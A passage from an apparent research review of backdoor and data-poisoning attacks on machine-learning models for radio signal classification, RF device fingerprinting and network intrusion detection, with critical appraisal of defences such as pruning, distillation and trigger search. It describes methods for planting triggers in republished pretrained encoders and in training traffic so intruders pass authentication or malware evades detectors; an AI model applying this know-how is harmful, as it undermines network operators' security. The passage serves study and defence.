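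Activation clustering also failed to detect the attack. Salmi and Bogucka measured the separation of the two clusters by the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart and is near 0 when they overlap. They expected a score of at least 0.4 if detection succeeded, but obtained about 0.07. However, they clustered clean and triggered test signals, whereas Huang, Liu and Wang clustered the training signals of one label at a time. Splitting signals from 11 modulation schemes into two groups may reflect differences between the schemes. It is therefore unclear whether the usual procedure, applied to the poisoned training data, would have detected the attack.

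Salmi and Bogucka (2026) provide better evidence on the phase problem in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*. They simulated a fading channel with a random phase, uniform over the full circle, for every symbol. Their attacker, who has the training data but not the model, estimates which short window of the signal most influences classification. Before transmission, the attacker adds a weak pattern there that imitates typical signals of the target class. Because the pattern occupies only part of the signal, the channel rotates it together with its surroundings and preserves the relation between them, whereas a trigger that rotates the whole signal has no such relation to preserve.

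With about 4% of the samples altered, this attack succeeded against a convolutional network in 68.7% of cases at −16 dB and 80.3% at 16 dB. An earlier attack that adds weak noise at random positions succeeded in 22.7% and 73.6% of cases, respectively. The newer attack's rates are well below the 95% in the amplifier study, but they come from a simulation that includes the effect most likely to defeat a rotation.

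The defence results in this second paper need some caution because the Neural Cleanse range and the STRIP figures are identical to those for the amplifier attack, although the triggers are quite different. The activation clustering results are new, with detection rates of 72% for the attack with random vectors, 29% for the one with noise at random positions, and 8% for the one aimed at the most influential window.

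## Device authentication built on a backdoored pretrained model

Radio-frequency fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by small manufacturing flaws that show in its signal. The model has to distinguish devices even when they send the same message with the same modulation scheme. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples of such flaws: a mismatch between the I and Q parts of the circuit, an oscillator that runs slightly off its nominal frequency, and an amplifier that distorts strong signals in its own way. A hypothetical device that amplifies Q by 2% more than I would transmit the point (1, 1) as (1, 1.02).

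The method suits cheap connected devices, which may lack the processing power for cryptography and whose network addresses are easy to forge. The model's input is usually the preamble, the fixed opening of a packet. Because its contents are always the same, any difference between two received preambles comes from the transmitter, the receiver, noise or the signal's path.

A fingerprinting model needs labelled signals from the devices it will identify. Public datasets contain other devices, so developers have to record their own signals, which is slow and costly. Pretraining reduces the number of labelled signals they need. A developer first trains an encoder on unlabelled signals from any devices. The encoder is a network that turns each signal into a list of numbers called a representation. The developer then trains a small classifier on the representations of a few labelled signals. With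 this approach, Ma and colleagues identified moving devices outside the receiver's line of sight with over 90% accuracy, using 20 packets per device.

Developers could also download an encoder, as others download language models or xApps. Most fingerprinting studies still train from scratch, according to Ma and colleagues, but suitable encoders are appearing. *Radio-FM* (2026) describes IQFM, an encoder that developers can adapt to fingerprinting and other tasks, and *Multimodal Wireless Foundation Models* (2025) adapts a pretrained model to tell four mobile base stations apart.

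### Poisoning labelled fingerprints

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting* (2024) describes the earliest attack on fingerprinting, which did not involve a pretrained model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter 10% of the labelled training signals, perhaps in cloud storage, but cannot see or control the training. The attacker wants the network to identify every signal containing the trigger as one chosen device.

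The attacker trains a simple substitute network on the signals they control and divides each 256-sample signal into eight blocks. They then use LIME, a method for explaining a model's decisions, to set random blocks to zero and estimate which block matters most for recognising the target device. The attacker puts the trigger in that block. To choose the trigger's values, the attacker trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs signals, and averages the compressed versions of the target device's signals. The trigger therefore carries features of that device. The attack should work on a network the attacker has never seen, provided that network relies on the same part of the signal as the substitute.

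Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on Wi-Fi and on LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard, and it succeeded more than 97% of the time in most cases. Clean accuracy changed by at most two percentage points on two of the Wi-Fi datasets, but on ORACLE, a dataset of 16 radios of the same model, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 87.6%.

The defender in these tests had clean labelled data equal to 30% of the training set. Pruning half of the network and retraining it at the original learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, had little effect on the backdoor. Raising that rate fivefold lowered the attack success rate to between 47% and 71% on the Wi-Fi convolutional networks with I/Q input, and to 8% on one set of spectrograms. Zhao and colleagues report only attack success rates for these Wi-Fi tests, so it is unclear how much the higher learning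 rate reduced accuracy on clean data.

### Retraining a public encoder

The 2024 attack requires labelled signals from the victim's own devices, which the developer of a security system is likely to guard. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack without that requirement. The attacker downloads a clean encoder, plants a backdoor in it and republishes it as an improved version. The victim then downloads this version and trains a classifier on top of it. The attack is a form of model poisoning and leaves the victim's own data clean.

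The victim's classifier receives only the signal's representation, so an attacker who controls the representation of a triggered signal controls the classifier's entire input.

The attacker retrains the encoder on unlabelled signals collected from other devices. Zhao and colleagues used a fifth as many signals as the original pretraining. To justify using substitute data, they compared two datasets. The raw signals formed separate groups, but an encoder's representations of them spread across the same region, so a change learned on one dataset can affect the other. Their pretraining, substitute and victim data apparently came from the same five collections, though with different devices and conditions, so it is unclear how much the substitute data can differ from the victim's signals and still work.

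The attacker adds triggers to 10% of the substitute signals. Each trigger is a burst of random noise 48 samples long, and the attacker creates half of the triggers by reversing the sign of the others. If the encoder is approximated as a linear function, *f*(*x*) = *Wx* + *b*, a trigger τ shifts the representation by *W*τ, and −τ shifts it equally far in the opposite direction. The distance between τ and −τ is twice the magnitude of τ, whereas two unrelated bursts of that magnitude are typically about 1.4 times the magnitude apart. This separation should make it easier for the encoder to learn a different response to each trigger. Zhao and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't compare paired triggers with unpaired ones.

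Next, the attacker assigns each trigger τⱼ a target representation eⱼ and retrains the encoder to minimise two sums:

$$\min_{\theta_b}\ \sum_{x\in D_{\text{clean}}}\big\|f_{\theta_b}(x)-f_{\theta}(x)\big\|^2\;+\;\sum_{x\in D_{\text{poisoned}}}\big\|f_{\theta_b}(x\oplus\tau_j)-e_j\big\|^2$$

Here θ stands for the clean encoder's parameters and θ_b for the backdoored encoder's. The first sum keeps each clean signal's representation close to the one the clean encoder gives it. The second moves each triggered signal's representation toward its target. Neither sum contains a device label, because the clean encoder provides the target representations for clean signals and the attacker chooses those for triggered ones.

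A simplified example shows what happens at the victim's end. Suppose a representation has two numbers, *u* and *v*, and the victim's classifier picks the device with the highest score:

| Device | Score | At (1, 0) | At (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2*u* − *v* | 2 | −1 |
| B | −*u* + 2*v* | −1 | 2 |
| C | −*u* − *v* | −1 | −1 |

A trigger with target (1, 0) makes any signal pass as device A, and one with target (0, 1) makes it pass as device B. For a different victim, with other devices and other scores, the (1, 0) trigger might make signals pass as device C. The attacker cannot choose which device a trigger will impersonate, because the attacker fixes the representation before the classifier exists.

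Zhao and colleagues therefore use eight triggers with widely spread targets. One target is all zeros, one has the same value throughout, and six are cosine waves of different frequencies and amplitudes, at right angles to one another. An earlier design for language models, with targets made of 1s and −1s, usually reached fewer devices, and in some tests its eight triggers reached only two.

### Success rates on Wi-Fi and LoRa

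The experiments used nine encoders and five datasets, three of Wi-Fi signals and two of LoRa signals. Five encoders took I/Q samples and four took spectrograms, which show how a signal's energy is spread over frequency and time. Some were trained contrastively, to give similar representations to two distorted copies of the same signal. The others were versions of BERT and the masked autoencoder, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of their input.

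Because the attacker has no chosen target device, Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful when the classifier assigns a triggered signal to any wrong device. The table gives the range over the nine encoders. For reference, its fifth column gives the calculated success rate if each trigger made the classifier assign every signal to a single device and all devices were equally common. With ten devices, this rate would be 90%, because the classifier would still label signals from that device correctly.

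| Dataset | Devices | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate | Rate if all signals go to one device | Devices reached by eight triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE (Wi-Fi) | 16 | 55.7–96.8% | 90.8–93.8% | 93.8% | 2–8 |
| WiSig (Wi-Fi) | 130 | 78.6–98.7% | 89.7–98.8% | 99.2% | 5–8 |
| CORES (Wi-Fi) | 58 | 95.1–99.99% | 87.3–97.3% | 98.3% | 3–8 |
| NetSTAR (LoRa) | 10 | 72.5–97.3% | 72.8–89.5% | 90.0% | 3–7 |
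| Zhao and colleagues' own (LoRa) | 10 | 57.6–90.9% | 89.4–90.8% | 90.0% | 3–5 |

Most results are close to the reference value, so the triggers worked almost as well as they could if each led to one device. But random guessing among ten devices would also be wrong 90% of the time, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a trigger reliably impersonates one device or just makes the model's answers random. The last column gives some evidence of impersonation, but it counts how many devices the triggers reached, not how consistently each trigger led to the same one.

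The success rate also includes mistakes the model would make without the trigger. One spectrogram encoder misidentified 42% of clean signals in the researchers' own LoRa data, so its 90% success rate is less impressive than the same figure would be for an accurate model. As a control, the researchers also added triggers to signals for encoders without a backdoor. Accuracy dropped by between 0.02 and 5.75 percentage points, so the triggers alone explain little of the attack's success.

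Clean accuracy stayed the same or rose in 22 of the 45 combinations of dataset and encoder. It fell by more than one percentage point in 11, and the largest drop was 5.5 points, on ORACLE. On the researchers' own LoRa data it rose by as much as 7.8 points, which suggests that some of these changes are chance variation between training runs. A victim would be unlikely to notice the changes without the original encoder to compare against.

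Larger encoders held more backdoors. Zhao and colleagues compared encoders with 0.6, 1.3 and 2.3 million parameters, and found that attacks on the smaller ones succeeded less often as the number of triggers grew. This fits Manoj and Blum's theorem about spare capacity.

### Fine-tuning and other defences

Defences that search the training data for poisoned examples, such as activation clustering, don't help the victim, whose data contains none. The developer could instead fine-tune the downloaded encoder by training it further on clean signals. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning different shares of the parameters. Clean accuracy improved, but the attack success rate stayed high in most cases. It dropped slightly only for BERT with I/Q input when they updated 60% of the parameters.

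An extended version of the study, *Unveiling the Threat* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this may be because the neurons that respond to a trigger stay inactive on clean signals, so training on clean data does not change them. The third weight in Manoj and Blum's linear case stays unchanged for the same reason.

Neither version reports a test of fine-tuning at a much higher learning rate, which had weakened the 2024 attack, so it is unclear whether more aggressive fine-tuning would remove the backdoor and how much it would degrade the model. Fine-tuning can also help an attacker. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents an image-encoder backdoor that fine-tuning activates.

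The extended study also tested a defence based on distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect encoder by contrastive training on clean data, then trains the suspect encoder to imitate that copy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this cannot effectively counter the attack, but the results vary by dataset. On WiSig and CORES, the attack's success rate fell below 50% in 11 of 18 cases. In the best case, BERT on CORES, it fell from 94% to 11% while clean accuracy stayed above 99%. On ORACLE and NetSTAR, it never fell below 66%.

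Distillation sometimes greatly reduced clean accuracy. On the researchers' own LoRa data, one encoder's clean accuracy fell from 91% to 51%, while the attack still succeeded 82% of the time. A developer who lacks the triggers can measure the loss of accuracy but not the attack's success rate, and so cannot tell whether distillation has worked.

Detecting individual triggered signals was also difficult. The signals were roughly 155 to 200 times as powerful as the triggers. With triggers added, an isolation forest, which finds unusual data points, flagged slightly more signals on three datasets and slightly fewer on the other two. STRIP, the entropy test that also failed against the amplifier trigger, found only tiny differences between backdoored and clean encoders.

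A simpler precaution addresses the study's scenario, in which the attacker republishes somebody else's model. The developer can download the encoder from its original provider and compare the file's cryptographic hash with the one the provider published. This would expose an altered copy but would not help against a dishonest provider.

### From recorded signals to a radio link

If every device the model knows is allowed to join the network, an intruder only needs to be mistaken for one of them and can try the eight triggers in turn. Zhao and colleagues, however, added triggers to signals from devices the classifier already knew and counted how often it mistook one for another. The attack would probably also work for an unknown transmitter, because the attacker trained the encoder to move triggered signals from many devices to the same place, but they report no test of this.

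Real devices produced the signals in all five datasets, but the researchers added the triggers to the recordings afterwards. They describe no test in which a radio transmitted a trigger. For the extended study, they recorded five LoRa devices at three positions in a 4.4 by 5.1 metre office. The attack remained effective at all three, but it succeeded less often at the position closest to the receiver, where clean accuracy was higher. They suggest that a trigger has less influence on a clearer signal. The test covers changes in the channel between the device and the receiver, but not the channel's effect on the trigger.

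A transmitted trigger would pass through the intruder's imperfect hardware, pick up echoes and noise, and be processed by the receiver before reaching the encoder. Phase shifts are a particular problem for triggers that come in pairs of opposite sign. A shift of half a cycle multiplies every sample by −1, so a triggered signal *x* + τ arrives as −*x* − τ. An encoder trained on signals of any phase would treat this as an ordinary signal with the opposite trigger, and the classifier may assign it to a different device. Other shifts would produce a pattern that matches neither trigger. Accurate phase correction at the receiver would avoid both problems.

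An attacker can also try to impersonate a particular device without access to the model's training. *Replicating the Signature* (2026) describes an attack that estimates the device's hardware flaws and generates signals with the same flaws.

### Confusions that nobody planted

A fingerprinting model can also let intruders in when nobody has tampered with it. Cao, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting*, trained convolutional networks on I/Q samples and tested them at other times and places. The networks often consistently mistook one device for another specific device. When an outsider's transmitter repeated the signals used in training, a network trained to recognise four authorised devices identified it as device 4 in 98% of cases. When the transmitter sent random signals, the network most often identified it as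 device 3, in 48% of cases.

Cao and colleagues attribute this to the network learning more than the device's fingerprint. An authorised device's signals also contain traces of the receiver, the room and the message, and the network used these along with the fingerprint. An outsider who sends the same message to the same receiver reproduces everything except the fingerprint. Rejecting answers with less than 95% confidence stopped only 5% to 21% of the outsider's signals. Developers have little theory for predicting such problems, since research on fingerprint authentication remains largely empirical, as *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (2026) notes.

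Cao and colleagues say that attackers can exploit this behaviour as a backdoor, though it doesn't meet the usual definition because nobody planted it and the attacker has to discover which devices the network confuses. Training from scratch on trustworthy data removes a planted backdoor, but it can reproduce these confusions unless the developer also separates the fingerprint from its surroundings. The developer can, however, find them without knowing any trigger by testing with unknown transmitters and in new conditions.

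Because of the 98% figure, researchers testing a planted backdoor over the air should measure how often an outsider's transmitter passes as an authorised device without the trigger as well as with it.

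## Intrusion detectors taught to ignore marked traffic

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Many learned detectors classify flows, each a statistical summary of one connection between two machines. The summary includes features such as the connection's duration, the number of packets and the time between them.

CICFlowMeter, the program that produced the flows in the widely used CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, computes more than 80 features. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, the first packet sets the forward direction, and the program calculates many features separately for each direction. A sender can change several features by waiting before it sends a packet. Suppose a client sends packets at 0, 0.2 and 1.0 seconds and the server replies at 0.1 and 0.9 seconds. The flow has a duration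 of 1.0 second, a rate of 5 packets per second and a longest gap of 0.7 seconds. If the client waits three more seconds before its last packet, the duration rises to 4.0 seconds and the rate falls to 1.25 packets per second.

The attacker usually wants the detector to label malicious flows as benign when they carry the trigger. Malware could then contact its controller or copy files out of the network without setting off an alarm. The detector would still catch other attacks, so its operator would have little reason to distrust it. A backdoor that made benign traffic look malicious would be easier to notice, because operators investigate false alarms.

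### Poisoning without control over the labels

In *BadNets* and the rotation attack on modulation classifiers, the attacker chose the labels of the poisoned examples. That is a strong assumption when a security company labels its own traffic. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and presents a clean-label attack. The attacker can add connections to benign traffic that ends up in the training data, but cannot remove connections or change labels. The attacker also knows which features the detector uses and has a small labelled sample of similar traffic.

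The detector in the main experiments groups the connections that one internal machine makes through one port within 30 seconds, then computes counts, sums, minima and maxima for each group. A trigger therefore has to change the statistics of a whole group.

The attacker first finds the features that most influence the classification, because a trigger in a feature the model doesn't use would have no effect. Severi and colleagues compared three ways to find them. SHAP, a method based on game theory, estimates how much each feature shifts a model's predictions, but it requires many queries to the victim's model. The other two methods fit a decision tree to the attacker's own data and score each feature by how well it separates benign from malicious traffic. One measures separation by entropy and the other by Gini impurity, a similar quantity. Entropy worked best on average, so the attacker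 doesn't need access to the victim's model.

The attacker takes the eight highest-scoring features and picks a high value for each, the 95th percentile among malicious examples. High values are practical because the attacker can only add traffic. If a group has 3 connections and the chosen value is 15, the attacker makes 12 more. The attacker then finds the real malicious example closest to the chosen values and copies the run of connections that produced it to use as the trigger. In training, the trigger appears only in benign traffic, so the model learns to associate its statistics with the benign label. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to malicious traffic.

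Connections copied from malware may look out of place in benign traffic. To disguise them, Severi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which others, with a probability distribution for each. The probability of a complete connection record is the product of these distributions:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p\big(x_i \mid \text{the variables that } x_i \text{ depends on}\big)$$

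Suppose the important features require TCP and port 80. The generator keeps those values and draws a service from those seen on port 80 in the attacker's data. It then draws a connection state that fits the service, a packet count, and a byte count that fits the packet count. Each draw depends on earlier ones, so the combination resembles real traffic.

The main test used recordings of the Neris botnet, a group of infected computers under one controller, from the CTU-13 dataset. With 0.1% of the training examples poisoned, the attack succeeded in up to 70% of cases against gradient boosting, a model that combines many small decision trees. With 1% poisoned, it succeeded in 95%. Performance on clean traffic fell only slightly, with an average drop of less than 0.037 in the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks detected.

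The attack was much weaker when an autoencoder computed the features. It succeeded in 7% of cases with 1% poisoning and 63% with 10% poisoning, even though the trigger made up 50 of the 100 connections in each example.

Feed-forward neural networks resisted the copied triggers better than gradient boosting did, but the generated triggers succeeded against them more than 70% of the time. That figure is poor evidence of a backdoor, because the attack is largely evasion. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues later noted in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) that the generated trigger often fools the neural network even when nobody has poisoned it.

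The evidence that the triggers look natural is also mixed. An isolation forest trained on clean data could barely find the poisoned examples, with F1 scores below 0.02. Severi and colleagues found that the poisoned and clean training sets differed less from each other than the ordinary training and test sets did, but this comparison is lenient because 99% of the poisoned set was unchanged. They acknowledge that the Bayesian network could generate connections that break the rules of TCP and could not occur on a real network.

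### From feature tables to packets

Many attacks on detectors alter the table of features directly. An outsider normally can't do this, because the victim's software computes the table from captured packets. In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) instead put the trigger in the packets and let the victim's software turn them into features. PCAP is the standard file format for captured packets.

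The attacker in this study controls one device and contributes only correctly labelled benign traffic. The trigger is a short burst of extra packets of the same length, with a set delay between them. When two machines are exchanging packets, the attacker adds them in matching pairs, one in each direction. Chathoth and Lee designed the packets to avoid the warnings that Wireshark, a common analysis program, displays when a connection breaks protocol rules. After training, the attacker adds similar bursts to malicious traffic.

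Chathoth and Lee tested the attack on traffic from a simulated industrial control system and from nine connected devices. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the success rate ranged from 39% for the Mirai botnet to 98% for two other attack types. They suggest the Mirai rate was low because each device contributed few packets. Longer bursts generally worked better. The attack also worked on traffic from devices that the attacker didn't control during training. In their test, activation clustering didn't separate triggered attacks from benign traffic.

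Chathoth and Lee report no results for triggered traffic on a detector without a backdoor. The detector's features include running averages over all the traffic from a given address, so adding ordinary-looking packets to an attack dilutes those averages and might hide the attack even without a backdoor. They inserted the packets into stored recordings, so the experiments also don't show how the bursts would behave on a live network.

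### A backdoor from about 130 flows

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues at the defence company Thales in Germany report backdoors with far less poisoning. They trained a neural network with five hidden layers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and concluded that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough for an effective backdoor.

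The dataset has 16,233,002 flows. Spelter and colleagues used 80% of them, about 13 million, for training, so 0.001% of the training set is about 130 flows. The true number may be lower because they removed invalid flows and focused on the most common types of attack.

The table shows their results for brute-force attacks, which try long lists of passwords. The flow counts are calculated from the size of the full dataset, and the last column gives the success rate after pruning, a defence explained below.

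| Poisoning rate | Approximate number of flows | Attack success rate | Success rate after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 260 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 650 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 1,300 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 6,500 | 100% | 1% |

At 0.001%, the attack failed almost three-quarters of the time. It became reliable at only about 650 flows. Other triggers may need fewer, since Spelter and colleagues describe success rates, averaged over four attack types, that are close to the maximum for some timing features at the lowest poisoning rates.

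The 0.005% figure looks small partly because the dataset is large. In Severi and colleagues' smallest dataset, even 0.1% would have been a single example. If Manoj and Blum's finding that extra clean data doesn't help the defender holds for intrusion detectors, the count of 650 flows would be a better measure of the attacker's task than the percentage.

When the trigger changed only one feature, timing features were the most vulnerable, including the longest gap in a flow and the total time between packets in each direction. Triggers that changed a single packet rate needed more poisoning, but one that combined two approached 100% success even at the lowest poisoning levels. Timing may not be the weakest point of every detector. Chathoth and Lee's attack worked best on features related to packet size, perhaps because all their trigger packets had the same length.

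Spelter and colleagues don't state what happened to the labels of the poisoned flows. They describe an attacker with limited control over the training data, who might either relabel 130 malicious flows as benign, which requires access to the labels, or change a feature in 130 flows that are already benign, which someone who merely sends traffic could perhaps do. The second would be a clean-label attack, which usually needs more poisoned examples, so the low numbers would be more surprising. Without this detail, it is unfair to compare 0.001% with the 0.1% in Severi and colleagues' clean-label attack.

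The single-feature triggers can also produce impossible data. In the example at the start of this section, a longer wait changed both the duration and the packet rate. If an attacker edits the table so that the five-packet flow lasts 4.0 seconds but leaves its rate at 5 packets per second, the row describes a connection that can't exist, and a defender could find it with simple arithmetic. An attacker who sends real packets would avoid the contradiction but would change several features at once. Spelter and colleagues don't describe a test with real packets.

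### Searching for the trigger

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, which failed against the amplifier trigger, looks for the smallest change that would move all inputs into a given class. Because a backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class, the change for that class should be unusually small and its anomaly index high.

Severi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this doesn't work for a detector that only distinguishes benign from malicious traffic, because the method needs more finely divided labels. With only two classes, the median lies halfway between their values. Both values are equally far from it, so that distance is also the median absolute deviation. Each class therefore gets an index of 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67, however different the two values are, and neither can reach the alarm level of 2.

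Spelter and colleagues, whose detector also distinguishes types of attack, found that Neural Cleanse was ineffective without substantial changes. Flow features have very different scales and meanings, which makes a joint search over all of them unstable, so they search one feature at a time. They take flows that the model doesn't label benign and alter that feature in all of them by adding a fixed amount, replacing the value with a constant, or substituting values from real benign flows. For each feature, they record the smallest change that makes the model label enough of the flows (for example, 80%) benign.

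The results can be misleading because clean detectors are also sensitive to some features. In one test, Spelter and colleagues poisoned the rate of packets coming back from the server. The search had to change that feature by 4.0, in the model's normalised units, to cross the 80% threshold. A change of only 0.48 in an unpoisoned timing feature was also enough, and the poisoned feature ranked 21st.

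They therefore compare the suspect model with a baseline. They train a second model of the same design by distillation on a small set of trusted data and run the same search on both. Two differences matter for each feature *i*: how much the smallest successful change differs between the models, and how much the highest success rate differs. Dividing each difference by the largest value found for any feature gives two numbers between 0 and 1, *dᵢ* and *aᵢ*. The final score is:

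$$\text{score}_i=\frac{d_i+a_i+\sqrt{d_i^2+a_i^2}}{3}$$

When the team poisoned flow duration, that feature had the largest difference in the size of the change, so *d* = 1. Its success rate differed by 0.1625 between the models, and the largest such difference for any feature was 0.1850, so *a* = 0.88. The score is (1 + 0.88 + 1.33) / 3 = 1.07. The next-highest feature scored 0.67, so the method clearly identified the trigger.

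It was less successful when the poisoned feature was the total time between packets from the server. That feature scored 0.889, while the server's unpoisoned packet rate scored 0.914. Spelter and colleagues nevertheless write that the poisoned feature consistently scored well above the others. The two features are related, since longer gaps mean fewer packets per second. An analyst would therefore still be led to the right part of the traffic, but a defender who acted only on the top feature would treat the wrong one.

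The score also can't show whether a model has a backdoor. Each difference is divided by the largest one, so some feature always has *d* = 1 and a score of at least 0.67, even if the two models are nearly identical. Spelter and colleagues report no ranking for a clean model, which would show how high features typically score when there is no backdoor.

### Removing the poison from the data or the model

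Spelter and colleagues suggest two remedies for defenders who have found a likely trigger. One is to delete or correct the training flows that match it and train a new model, but they give no results for this.

In 2024, Severi and colleagues tested a data-cleaning method against their own clean-label attack. The method requires neither knowledge of the trigger nor trusted data. A clean-label attacker poisons only benign traffic, usually in a small number of similar examples, so the defender groups the benign examples by their four most important features and assumes that the largest group is clean. The defender then trains a model on that group and the malicious examples, and measures its loss on each remaining group. The defender adds the groups with the lowest loss to the training set and repeats the process until the set includes 80% of the groups. Poisoned groups tend to remain among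 the last 20%, because a clean model classifies their contents as malicious.

With gradient boosting on the Neris data, discarding the remaining groups cut the attack success rate from 51–88% to 0–6%. The F1 score on clean traffic ranged from 86% to 97%, compared with about 96% for an ordinary model in the 2023 study, so the defence sometimes discarded useful data. Replacing the important features in suspicious groups with values from clean ones kept F1 scores between 91% and 95%, but the attack still succeeded up to 11% of the time. More of the poison from the Bayesian network got through. Severi and colleagues warn that an attacker could mix important and unimportant features to keep the poisoned examples from forming a group.

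The other remedy from Spelter and colleagues is to prune the model. They compare how each neuron responds to inputs with and without the suspected trigger, then disable the neurons that contribute most to the backdoor. They continue until the attack success rate falls below a chosen limit, then fine-tune the remaining network on clean data it hasn't seen.

For brute-force attacks, pruning reduced the success rate to 3% or less at four of the five poisoning rates. At the fifth, 0.005%, 26% of triggered attacks still got through. Spelter and colleagues note that this was the lowest rate at which the attack always worked before pruning, but they don't explain why more heavily poisoned models were easier to repair. They mention no repeated runs for this test, so chance may account for the exception. They write that the pruned models kept their normal performance but give no figures.

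These results are better than those for device fingerprinting, where pruning half of a network barely affected the backdoor. In the Thales tests, however, the defender already had a candidate trigger and could choose which neurons to prune by their response to it. If the ranking picks the wrong feature, pruning may remove the wrong neurons.

Both the distilled baseline and the fine-tuning require trusted data. Severi and colleagues argue that such data is expensive in security because experts have to examine the traffic. They tested a defence called Selective Amnesia, which makes a network forget everything and then retrains it on clean data. A clean set 1% the size of the training data didn't stop the attack, and a 5% set only reduced the attack's success rate from about 65% to 30%.

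### Cutting the paths that a trigger uses

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, developed a repair that needs neither a trusted dataset nor retraining. It applies to networks whose neurons output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. For any one input, the neurons at zero have no effect, and the researchers call the paths through the other neurons active paths. Along these paths the network is a linear formula, so the defender can calculate how much each feature contributes to the output.

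Suppose a network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two hidden neurons, which receive 2*x* − *y* and *y* − 3*x*. The output is 4 times the first neuron plus 5 times the second. When *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, the first neuron receives 1 and the second receives −2, so the second outputs zero. The output is then 4(2*x* − *y*) = 8*x* − 4*y*, so *x* contributes 8 and *y* contributes −4.

Høyheim and colleagues calculate the contributions for all flows that the model labels benign and sort the flows into clusters. They expect flows with the trigger to form their own cluster, because the same feature dominates each of those decisions. They identify the feature by comparing that cluster with the largest one. They then find the paths that flows in the suspicious cluster often use and flows in the largest cluster don't, and zero the weights from the trigger feature into those paths.

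They tested the method on about 1.9 million flows from simulated attacks on a small company. The trigger was a maximum time-to-live of 66. Time-to-live is a number in each packet that limits how many routers the packet can pass through, and clean flows had maximum values from 62 to 64. They put the trigger in 1% of the data, half of it malicious, and relabelled those malicious flows as benign. By these figures, they relabelled about 9,600 flows, nearly one in six of all malicious flows.

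One cluster contained 3,233 flows, all with a value of 66. Before the repair, the model correctly identified 5.19% of malicious flows with the trigger. Afterwards it identified 90.91%, while its accuracy on clean malicious flows fell from 91.34% to 90.91%. For a trigger that used both the maximum and minimum time-to-live, the repair raised accuracy on triggered malicious flows from 0% to 90.48%.

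This was a favourable test because the trigger value never occurred in clean traffic and affected about 150 times as many flows as the 130 in the Thales study. The method needs data in which the trigger appears often enough to form a cluster, and Høyheim and colleagues didn't test lower poisoning rates. Time-to-live also isn't very useful for recognising attacks, so removing some of its influence does little harm to detection. The harm could be greater for flow duration or packet gaps, which a detector may need. Høyheim and colleagues add that the method can't distinguish a backdoor from an innocent but excessive reliance on one feature, so an analyst has to decide.

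### Errors in the benchmark datasets

Several of these results depend on datasets with known errors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicate packets, wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and incorrect labels among the problems in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and its predecessor, CIC-IDS2017. *Introducing a Comprehensive, Continuous, and Collaborative Survey of Intrusion Detection Datasets* (2024) reports that researchers have also found mistakes in how the makers of the 2018 dataset carried out the attacks.

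Such errors can substantially change a detector's measured performance, as *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) notes for the 2017 data. That study used a corrected release and also removed exact duplicates and identical flows with conflicting labels. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) examined both datasets, and improved versions have since become available. Spelter and colleagues mention removing invalid flows from the 2018 data but don't mention using a corrected version.

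One error in the 2018 dataset may have directly affected Spelter and colleagues' results. *NetSentry* (2022), which presents a detector for large-scale attacks, reports that two attacks went wrong during recording. The traffic for a password attack on file servers and for a slow denial-of-service attack, which tries to overwhelm a web server, contained only packets that open or reset a connection. Flows from the two attacks could therefore look much alike, although one is labeled brute force and the other denial of service. Spelter and colleagues' clean model often confused these two classes. They attribute this confusion to overlapping features. Their reported pruning results are also for the brute-force class.

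Incorrect flow construction and timestamps affect durations and gaps, so they could particularly undermine the finding that timing features are the most vulnerable. In their test on the 2018 data, Severi and colleagues avoided CICFlowMeter's errors by using another program, Zeek, to extract connections from the original packets, but the recorded attacks or labels could still contain errors.

The choice of program also changes how many records a given poisoning rate represents. York University's *Large-Scale Intrusion Detection Dataset (BCCC-CSE-CIC-IDS2018)*, a reworked version of the 2018 dataset, has 46 million records instead of 16 million, so 0.001% of it is 460 records. Its makers corrected labels for denial-of-service attacks by matching them to the attackers' addresses instead of the time of the attack. Mislabelled flows make poison harder to find in an audit. If 0.01% of the labels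 in a training set of 13 million flows were wrong by accident, an auditor would have to distinguish 130 poisoned flows from 1,300 accidentally mislabelled ones.

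## Beam selection trained jointly by many devices

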